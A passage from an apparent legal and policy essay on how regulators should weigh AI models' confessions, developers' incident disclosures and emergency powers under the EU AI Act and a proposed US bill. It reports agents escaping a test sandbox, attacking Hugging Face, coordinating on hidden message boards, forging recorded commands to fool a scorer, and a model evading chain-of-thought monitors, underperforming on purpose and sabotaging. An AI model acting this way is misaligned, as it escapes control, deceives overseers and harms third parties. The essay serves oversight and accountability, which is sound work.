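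An investigator also needs more than faithfulness. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, since a trace can appear faithful and still omit the factor a monitor most needs to know about. Larkfield's model might accurately record every step of its log-in to the freight company but leave out that it had noticed the monitor and chosen a route around it. The same review cites evidence that internal traces may be more faithful than the answers users see, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines divergences between the two. The regulator should therefore ask Larkfield for the trace as well as the reply.

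That advice may become outdated. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6's. Sify attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and reports that Astra could sometimes deliberately underperform in tests, or carry out sabotage tasks, without monitors detecting it.

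OpenAI stressed that its researchers had instructed Astra to evade monitoring in those tests, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The tests measured what the model can do when told to, not what it tends to do. Still, if a model can keep a plan out of its trace, an innocent-looking trace is weaker evidence that there was no plan.

### False confessions

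People confess to things they did not do, sometimes under little pressure. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel asked students to type on a computer and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash it. The computer crashed by design, and the experimenter accused each student of pressing the key. None had, but 69 per cent signed a confession, 28 per cent came to believe it, and 9 per cent invented details of how it had happened. When the typing was fast and a supposed witness claimed to have seen the mistake, every student signed.

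A questioner can lead an AI model into a false confession. Li and colleagues began Claude Sonnet 4's replies with a phrase such as "My secret objective is" and let the model continue. The model revealed every detail of its real objective when it had no cover story. But when its instructions supplied an innocent-sounding decoy, it mentioned the decoy in 97 to 100 per cent of interrogations, often with fabricated details, and revealed far less of its real objective in three of the four tasks.

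A question can do the same thing less visibly. An engineer who asks "Why did you hide your traffic from the monitor?" assumes the fact in dispute. The easiest reply is to explain why, and a model whose training rewarded agreeable answers may do so. Asking "What did you do after the package server failed to respond?" reveals much less about what the engineer suspects.

Accurate details do not reliably show that a report is true. In 2010 the law professor Brandon Garrett examined the false confessions of 40 people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 38 cases, police claimed that the confession included specific facts about the crime, and Garrett concluded that the police had probably disclosed those facts during questioning. In Larkfield's case, a correct file name that the engineer had not mentioned would suggest independent knowledge, provided the name did not appear elsewhere in the context.

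Investigators can test a model's confession by restoring the model to the moment before the question and asking again, hundreds of times, in different words. They can also ask about an invented intrusion at a company the model never contacted. If the model confesses to that as well, its first confession is worth very little. Li and colleagues repeated each interrogation ten times and counted only details that appeared in at least half of the replies. A single transcript, like the one Larkfield enclosed, might be typical, or the company might have picked it from twenty replies because it preferred that one.

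Repetition, however, shows only whether an answer is stable. A model can give the same false answer every time, and ruling that out requires outside evidence.

### The rule that a confession needs support

In 1660 William Harrison disappeared from Chipping Campden, England. His servant, John Perry, said that his own mother and brother had murdered Harrison, and all three Perrys were hanged. Harrison came home about two years later. Cases like this helped persuade American courts that nobody should be convicted on a confession alone.

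The traditional rule requires independent evidence that the crime took place. Federal courts follow a version from *Opper v. United States* (1954), in which the Supreme Court required substantial independent evidence that a confession is trustworthy. That evidence need not prove the whole offence by itself.

The freight company's access logs would satisfy the traditional rule for the intrusion, because they show that an intrusion occurred. They would also make the rest of the confession somewhat more credible, as *Opper* allows. But they don't show whether the model knew it was breaking the rules of its task, so they should not count as corroborating its claim that it knew. A reasoning trace written before the log-in might support that claim, but only partly, since it comes from the same model as the confession.

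The corroboration rule binds prosecutors, but regulators and civil plaintiffs can usually rely on an uncorroborated admission. They would still have good reason to follow the rule before blaming a developer based only on its model's admission, because rates of false confession differ so much between models and between questions. A short suspension is different because a regulator may need to order one before any corroboration could arrive.

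### Admissions and denials

Courts tend to trust admissions because people seldom make statements that damage their own interests unless the statements are true. That reasoning applies poorly to a model, which pays no fine and may have learned to apologise readily. Whether its admissions deserve more weight than its denials depends on how often it makes false admissions and false denials.

The table applies the measured rates to a claim that the regulator considers exactly as likely as not before it asks.

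| Source | Test | Yes when true | Yes when false | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Opus 4.1, asked about injected thoughts | About 20% | 0 of 100 trials | At least 87% | About 45% |
| Lindsey | Opus 4.1, asked if anything is unusual | 42% | 20% | 68% | 42% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1, trained to admit errors, asked about hidden objectives | About 96% | 0–1% | About 99% | About 4% |

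The figure is "at least 87%" because 100 trials without an error cannot rule out an underlying false-report rate of up to 3 per cent. The first row also treats every unsuccessful trial as a "no", although some replies were garbled or named the wrong concept.

In the first test, an admission is strong evidence but a denial is almost worthless, because the model usually missed the injection. With the vaguer question, neither answer is worth much. After confession training, a denial is nearly as informative as an admission. Under instructions to keep its objective secret, the original GPT-4.1 denied having one every time, so its denial would be worth nothing.

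An admission from an ordinary model usually deserves more weight than a denial, as long as the question was neutral. A developer that wants a regulator to believe its model's denials should first use cases with known answers to show that the model would have admitted the misconduct.

### The model's words in an American court

American courts exclude most hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of its content. The Federal Rules of Evidence define the maker of such a statement as a person, so a model's output usually isn't hearsay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to those rules, adds the practical reason that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process.

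That reason applies better to a facial recognition program than to a chatbot, since a lawyer could question Larkfield's model at length. But the model would face no penalty for perjury, and its replies in court would have all the same problems as its replies to the engineer.

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating in court what a bystander said about a crime, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives this example in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them by default and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

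Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, as human testimony does. A human witness may be insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken about what they saw, and Roth thinks machines have analogous faults, which she calls "black box dangers". According to the abstract on Open Casebook, courts have variously treated machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence, or as a method behind an expert's opinion, and she finds the combination "intellectually incoherent". In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she extends the criticism to all information whose flaws cross-examination can't expose, including information from animals and absent human witnesses.

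The federal judiciary has proposed a narrower remedy. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods that have been reliably applied. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to machine output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a patient who uses an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed a disease. Critics told the committee that the rule could catch routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants.

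In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule. It narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence and added that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Specialists who spoke to the committee on 15 October had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

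Even if Rule 707 were in force, it would probably not cover most AI self-reports. A person needs no expertise to testify "I logged in to that computer", so the same statement from a model would fall outside the rule. The rule might apply if the model had analysed a server log and concluded that an intruder had disguised the traffic.

The committee's draft note is still a useful guide to how much weight to give an AI system's report. Under it, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access. Larkfield's transcript would do badly on all four until the company let outsiders question the model.

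### Whether the developer has confessed

Suppose a court admits the transcript. Larkfield could still argue that the words are the model's and not the company's.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website chatbot had given a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

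The decision does not bind American courts, and it concerns a different use of a system's words. The chatbot's statement was itself the wrongful act, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to inform customers and Moffatt lost money by relying on the statement. Larkfield's model was describing a past event to an engineer, and the freight company did not rely on the description. *Moffatt* supports holding a company responsible for its system's statements to the public, but it gives much less support to treating a model's every statement about itself as the company's own admission.

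The American rule on admissions covers statements by a party's employees and agents on matters within the scope of their work. A model is not an employee, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. The hearsay rule usually doesn't exclude a model's words, so the freight company would need the admissions rule only under Bellin's proposal, or if it wanted to argue that Larkfield itself had conceded the point.

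Larkfield can also adopt the model's statement as its own by showing that it believes the statement is true. It has probably adopted the confession if its letter reads "our model knowingly left the sandbox, as the enclosed transcript confirms", but probably not if the letter reads "we enclose the model's account, which we have not verified".

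## What a developer's disclosure is worth

Once Larkfield vouches for its model's account, the regulator has to decide how far to trust Larkfield. The company can see its own systems better than any outsider, but it has a lot to gain or lose from how it describes them.

### Why a damaging admission is credible

Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception to the hearsay rule because people seldom invent statements that damage themselves. When the speaker is unavailable to testify, a court can admit words that could have cost them money or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution. A court would not need this rule to admit Larkfield's letter, since it can already consider a party's own statements as evidence against that party. The reasoning behind the rule still helps a regulator decide how much weight to give the letter.

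Unlike its model, Larkfield can lose money by confessing. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities were not charging the company under the main US anti-hacking law. A company has little reason to invite such trouble over an event that never happened, so false admissions should be very rare. An admission therefore has a high likelihood ratio, even if developers often keep quiet about real incidents.

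The damage an admission does to a developer discourages lies, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company explained that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The original wording was misleading, even though it was more damaging to OpenAI than the correction.

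A developer also loses less by admitting something that is about to come out anyway. By 20 July, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, so OpenAI could not have stayed silent for long. Google was under similar pressure. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Such admissions are weak evidence of a company's candour, although whatever forced the company to disclose may corroborate what it says.

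### Separating the event from its cause, extent and remedy

Suppose Larkfield writes in its letter that a contractor configured the server badly, that the model copied only one file, and that a new monitor will prevent another escape. Admitting the escape harms Larkfield, but the other three claims help it.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar mixture in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught Reginald Harris driving with 19 kilograms of cocaine, and he told an investigator that he was delivering it for Fredel Williamson. Admitting that he knew about the cocaine harmed Harris, but naming a more important offender might have earned him a lighter sentence. The Court held that the exception to the hearsay rule for damaging statements covers only the remarks that are themselves incriminating. A regulator should likewise give extra weight only to the statements in Larkfield's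 letter that are themselves damaging to Larkfield.

The claim that the model escaped deserves the most weight. Larkfield saw the traffic, and it would not benefit from inventing it.

The claim about the cause is harder to establish, because Larkfield has to work out why something happened as well as report that it did. Blaming the contractor also suits Larkfield. The server may have been badly configured, but Larkfield's staff might also have ignored a warning about it.

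The report that the model copied one file describes something Larkfield observed, but the claim that it copied nothing else depends on how thoroughly Larkfield searched. OpenAI's first announcement mentioned only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, the company added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

The promise that the monitor will work is a prediction, and it deserves very little weight until someone has tested the monitor. OpenAI's experience that month shows why. According to its technical report, staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of a shared software server. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had identified, then restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness,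 and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

### What a developer can gain by disclosing

OpenAI's July announcement was also partly an advertisement. It described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", presented it as proof that such abilities work in the real world, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. It ended by quoting Hugging Face's chief executive expressing gratitude. This doesn't make the admission false, but a company that sells capable models does not harm itself by claiming that they are capable, so that claim is no more credible because it appears beside an admission.

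A developer can also gain by making an accident look like part of careful work. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. PBS quoted the company's explanation that safety testing comes before release because nobody yet knows what a model can do. That is a good reason to test models, but it doesn't explain why a test reached real organisations.

The developer also chooses what to leave out. In its announcement on 21 July, OpenAI described models "hyperfocused" on solving their test, which suggests too much diligence. It did not mention that the agents had been exchanging messages on a channel they had improvised. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed this in a conference presentation on 5 August. The company may not have understood the messages' importance in July, but a regulator that relied on the announcement would still have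 known about the break-in for two weeks without knowing that the agents had cooperated.

### Three accounts of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents left the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

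Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came first, on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected the attack to OpenAI. The company could tell from its own systems that an intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials. The huge number of automated actions pointed to AI agents, but Hugging Face did not know whose they were. It thought they might be using a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Neither guess was right, because the agents came from a developer's own safety test.

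A later timeline from Hugging Face, which Schneier reproduces, covers about 17,600 actions. The company recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer that they used as a base, and checked them against its platform's records. It concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

OpenAI could identify the models, but it needed Hugging Face's help to discover that they were responsible. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI staff to unusual activity on the company's own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, and Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was behind the attack. Hugging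 Face's investigation had also found the same storage account. This match is better corroboration than anything OpenAI could have published alone, because each company had collected its evidence before they shared it with each other.

OpenAI then invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' messages and reasoning traces, which Hugging Face had never had.

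| Question | Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an intrusion occur? | Yes, on the evidence of its own systems | Yes, on the evidence of both companies' records | Yes, on the evidence of transcripts and messages |
| How far did it go? | Internal datasets and credentials, with the assessment unfinished | Agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories | Relied on the two companies for some technical details |
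| Which models took part? | Unknown | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% of agents used the research model and about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents? | Unknown | No total in its account of the intrusion | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
| What was the motive? | No finding | To find material for the test, including solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

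The figure of 1,200 is rounded from 1,196, the number of agents whose records mentioned the main message board during the incident. OpenAI supplied all of their transcripts. To check whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. An agent that joined the attack without using that board could still be missing. The researchers relied on OpenAI's labels to divide the agents between the two models, because they could not question the research model themselves.

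### The disagreement about motive

In its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and Hugging Face concluded the same in its timeline. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which ExploitGym's creators estimate is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its targets. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face partly to look for records of other test runs that might show them how to deceive this scorer.

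Hugging Face could see which datasets the agents took, but this fits both a search for such records and a search for answers. The traces and messages distinguish between the two, so the researchers' account deserves more weight on what the agents were looking for.

It also changes the remedy. If the agents were stealing answers, OpenAI could keep the answers out of their reach. That would not have stopped agents that already had the flag and wanted to disguise how they got it. OpenAI hadn't built the transcript check that the agents were trying to fool, so they could have cheated successfully on the first day by submitting the flag.

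Early guesses about what the agents knew were no more accurate. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their conduct cheating. In the traces that Wijk and colleagues read, however, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it to help the group.

Those traces may be unfaithful, like any reasoning trace. But the agents tried to falsify their recorded commands and showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. That makes the traces somewhat better evidence of motive than they would be if the agents had expected them to be read.

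### The limits of the investigators' access

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. On the last visit OpenAI gave them a larger set, which led them to revise their findings significantly.

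OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' use of improvised message boards in May and their later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigation can therefore support claims about what the agents did, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was careful or careless.

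The researchers could request data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions was lost this way. They also acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

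The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied, but they could not rule it out.

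The records had problems too. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent made it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would be harder to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the machines that ran it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, but they did not have the transcripts they needed to check.

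### How long disclosures took

Three dates matter for each disclosure: when the event happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer told someone outside. A long gap before the developer notices suggests poor monitoring, and any delay after that is the developer's choice.

Anthropic disclosed the breaches of the three organisations on 30 July 2026. The faulty tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a later letter on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company involved in the testing, had seen anything unusual before 23 July, and whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs. They complained that Anthropic had not answered the first question in its reply to an earlier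 letter. If Anthropic discovered the intrusions on 23 July, as the question implies, the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months before Anthropic found it and announced it a week later.

Anthropic's October disclosure has a similar pattern. Hoefer dates the visa applications to May and August, so up to five months passed before the public heard of them. Most of the delay with the false homicide tip came before Anthropic noticed it. The Philadelphia police criticised both the slow detection and the slow report.

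Disclosure failed in a different way after OpenAI breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

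Waiting can make a disclosure more accurate. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, and then had to correct its description of the model. But a developer can report an event immediately and label the cause and extent as provisional. Hugging Face did this well in its notice, confirming the intrusion and saying that it was still assessing the effect on customers. OpenAI could likewise have told Australia that a breach had occurred without knowing why.

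### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

A disclosure can be strong evidence that something happened without its absence being strong evidence that nothing did. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model escaped from a developer's tests in the last three months. The developer notices half of all escapes and reports 80 per cent of those it notices, so it reports 40 per cent of all escapes. It mistakenly reports an escape in one of every 1,000 quarters without one.

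A report then has a likelihood ratio of 400 and raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 98 per cent. Silence occurs in 60 per cent of quarters with an escape and nearly all quarters without one, so its ratio is about 0.6 and it lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

OpenAI's records show how an honest company can miss an incident in progress. Agents were leaving messages for one another on the shared server by mid-May, and on 26 May an internal team saw one agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server improperly, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July staff found a serious compromise, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the messages. Axios'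 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 14 July, the day after the attack ended, whether its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI could sincerely have answered no.

OpenAI's monitoring also did not detect the attack on Hugging Face directly. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, and the stolen credentials turned up in the investigation that followed. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the attack.

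Comparing developers by their number of disclosures is misleading. A company that reports five incidents may have worse models than one that reports none, or it may have looked harder. CNA reports that independent researchers found some of this year's AI breakouts before the companies disclosed them.

A developer's silence becomes informative when the regulator knows how well the developer detects escapes. If Larkfield caught 95 per cent of escapes and reported all of them, a quarter with no reports would lower the probability of an escape from 10 per cent to about half of 1 per cent. Larkfield could support the 95 per cent figure by having outsiders stage escapes without warning its security team, then counting how many the team noticed. The result would apply only to escapes like the staged ones.

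### Ranking the corroboration

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that addresses the quality of the record. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes. They also ask developers to write a report afterwards and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

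A log is tamper-resistant only if the agent it records cannot change it. Larkfield could send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but never edits or deletes old ones. It could also calculate a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and give the hash to the regulator on the day of the incident. Anyone could later recalculate the hash to check that the log had not changed since. This check would not show that the log was complete, or that no agent had faked an entry as the system recorded it.

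The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face attack was both, so the victim had security records of its own. The visa applications look like a control incident without an intrusion. The State Department had the 20 forms, but its security logs may not have shown that an AI model sent them.

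The ranking below runs from the weakest support to the strongest.

| Source | What it establishes best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's narrative | That a damaging event occurred | The developer selects the facts and explains the cause |
| Logs that the developer has preserved | What the system did, and in what order | The developer holds them, and an agent may have altered them |
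| An affected party's records | That the event reached someone outside, and how far it went | They rarely reveal the model, its reasoning or events without a victim |
| An independent investigation with compelled access | The cause, the number of agents and what the developer knew | It is slow, and it still depends on the surviving logs |

The developer's narrative ranks lowest because it is the disclosure itself, and a longer version adds detail but no independent support. Preserved logs rank higher because they limit what the developer can plausibly claim later. An affected party's records rank higher still because neither the developer nor, usually, its model controls them. The order can change with the claim in dispute. OpenAI's transcripts were much better evidence of the motive than Hugging Face's records, which were excellent evidence of the intrusion.

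METR and Redwood's investigation falls short of the top category because OpenAI agreed to it and set its limits. According to The Decoder, METR wants broader investigations that examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work, and it accepts that this could take weeks or months.

The European Commission can go further than an invited researcher. The AI Act lets it demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator with such powers could ask for the records from before 26 June and after 13 July, and for the internal messages from 27 June, when OpenAI's staff decided to let the test continue.

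## Restricting a system before the facts are settled

An investigation with compelled access could answer most of the regulator's questions about Larkfield, but it might take months. Meanwhile, the regulator has a letter and a transcript, and Larkfield could restart the model tomorrow. The wording of the regulator's legal powers determines whether it may halt the model on that evidence.

### The thresholds in the EU AI Act

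Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool. The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models that many of those products run on. Four articles of the Act describe how either regulator can go from suspecting a problem to imposing restrictions.

| Article | Power | Words that set the threshold | Who must be heard first |
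|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | A national authority evaluates an AI system, then orders its correction, withdrawal or recall | "Sufficient reason to consider" that it presents a risk, for the evaluation; a finding that it "does not comply", for the order | The company, before the order |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists alerts the AI Office to a general-purpose model | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | Nobody before the alert; the Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, before acting on it |
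| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model itself | Documents are "insufficient" to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating systemic risks | The AI Board, but not necessarily the company |
| 93 | The Commission requests mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Serious and substantiated concern", for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate", for all measures | The company |

The company's right to be heard comes from the EU's general rules on product checks, which normally give it at least ten working days to respond. If the decision is too urgent for that, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

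"Reason to suspect" resembles reasonable suspicion, but it permits only an alert. "Serious and substantiated concern" requires evidence from an evaluation. This second standard is probably closer to reasonable grounds than to the balance of probabilities, because the Commission must substantiate a concern about a risk but doesn't have to show that harm will follow. The phrase is new, and the EU's courts will have to settle its meaning.

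That phrase applies only to mitigation measures. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are harsher, but they appear in a separate point of Article 93 with no evidential test of its own. A developer would argue that the Commission cannot need less evidence to withdraw a model than to request a new safeguard. The EU principle of proportionality supports that argument because it bars an authority from using a severe measure where a milder one would work.

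Under Article 79, a national authority can open an evaluation because a system seems dangerous, but it can ordinarily order a withdrawal only if it finds that the system breaks the Act. Article 82 partly fills this gap by letting an authority act against a "high-risk" system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The high-risk class includes recruitment tools and some medical devices.

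These powers are poorly suited to Larkfield's case if it has not released its model. The Act does not cover testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and Larkfield would argue that it never meant the test to reach the real world. The restrictions in Article 93 also concern the market. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from sale, but the article does not clearly let it stop the developer's own staff from using the model.

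The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Commission appears not to have restricted any model so far. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI, which GovAI described in September, belongs to the earlier, information-gathering stage.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create emergency powers over AI models. Section 8 of the more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary act on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover the development, deployment and internal use of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

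The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making that finding, based only on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another for substantially the same activity without materially different facts.

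A final order requires the full finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the order must also be accompanied by a technical assessment that uses them. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. This rule guards against a regulator repeatedly extending an easily obtained suspension without learning anything new.

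The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide the application within 30 days of receiving it. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, or on day 45 if that comes sooner. A developer that applies on the first day could therefore force the Secretary to issue a final order by day 38 or let the provisional order lapse.

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which co-wrote the bill, calls this "the burden of justifying the order", but the bill sets a lower standard than that phrase suggests. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same term for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support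 a reasonable belief. If courts used that definition, the government would never have to show that the danger was more likely than not.

The hearing also has limited independence, because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, judges the Secretary's own order. Courts could hear constitutional claims at any time, but they could not otherwise review a provisional order until a final one followed. A provisional order that lapsed might therefore never receive ordinary judicial review. A court could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Under that test, courts would mainly consider whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence.

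### Proving a risk

In Section 8, the definition of what the Secretary has to prove matters more than the low standard of proof. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to harm on the scale set in California's law (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage). The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or the model evading its developer's control.

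If tests show a 3 per cent chance that a model will cause a $2 billion blackout next month, the blackout will probably not happen, but the Secretary could still be almost certain that the risk exists. A statute that requires proof of a risk can therefore permit action against unlikely harms even if its standard of proof is high. How unlikely the harm can be depends on the meaning of "material", which the bill does not define.

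The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is also less demanding than "imminent" sounds, though courts would probably still require the harm itself to be reasonably close. If a model could cause a catastrophe at some point in the next five years, the risk is arguably present today, even though the harm may be years away. But if that were enough, nearly every catastrophic risk would be imminent and the word would add almost nothing to the definition, and courts usually avoid readings that make a word redundant.

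### Why Larkfield's admission might not be enough

If Larkfield's model crossed the training threshold, its escape would probably count as a "critical safety incident" under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's definition includes loss of control and, unlike California's, doesn't require death or injury. Larkfield would have to report it, but the Secretary might still be unable to restrict the model.

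Larkfield's admission is good evidence of the kind of conduct the bill lists, but poor evidence of how much harm the model could cause. The model copied one file, using a password that was on a public web page, and neither fact suggests that it could kill 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The Secretary would need evidence of what the model can do, such as tests in which it broke into well-defended hospital or power networks. The model's extra confession in the earlier example, that it had disguised its traffic, would make it more worrying to supervise but would not show that it could cause a catastrophe.

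Timing is another problem, because Larkfield has stopped the test and can argue that its current use of the model presents no imminent risk. The Secretary could reply that Larkfield is free to restart the test tomorrow. The bill gives some support to that reply, because it allows an order to be limited to specified circumstances. The Secretary might prohibit tests on any machine with a possible route to the internet until Larkfield has rebuilt the sandbox, without restricting anything else. But the Secretary would still need evidence that such a test could end in catastrophe.

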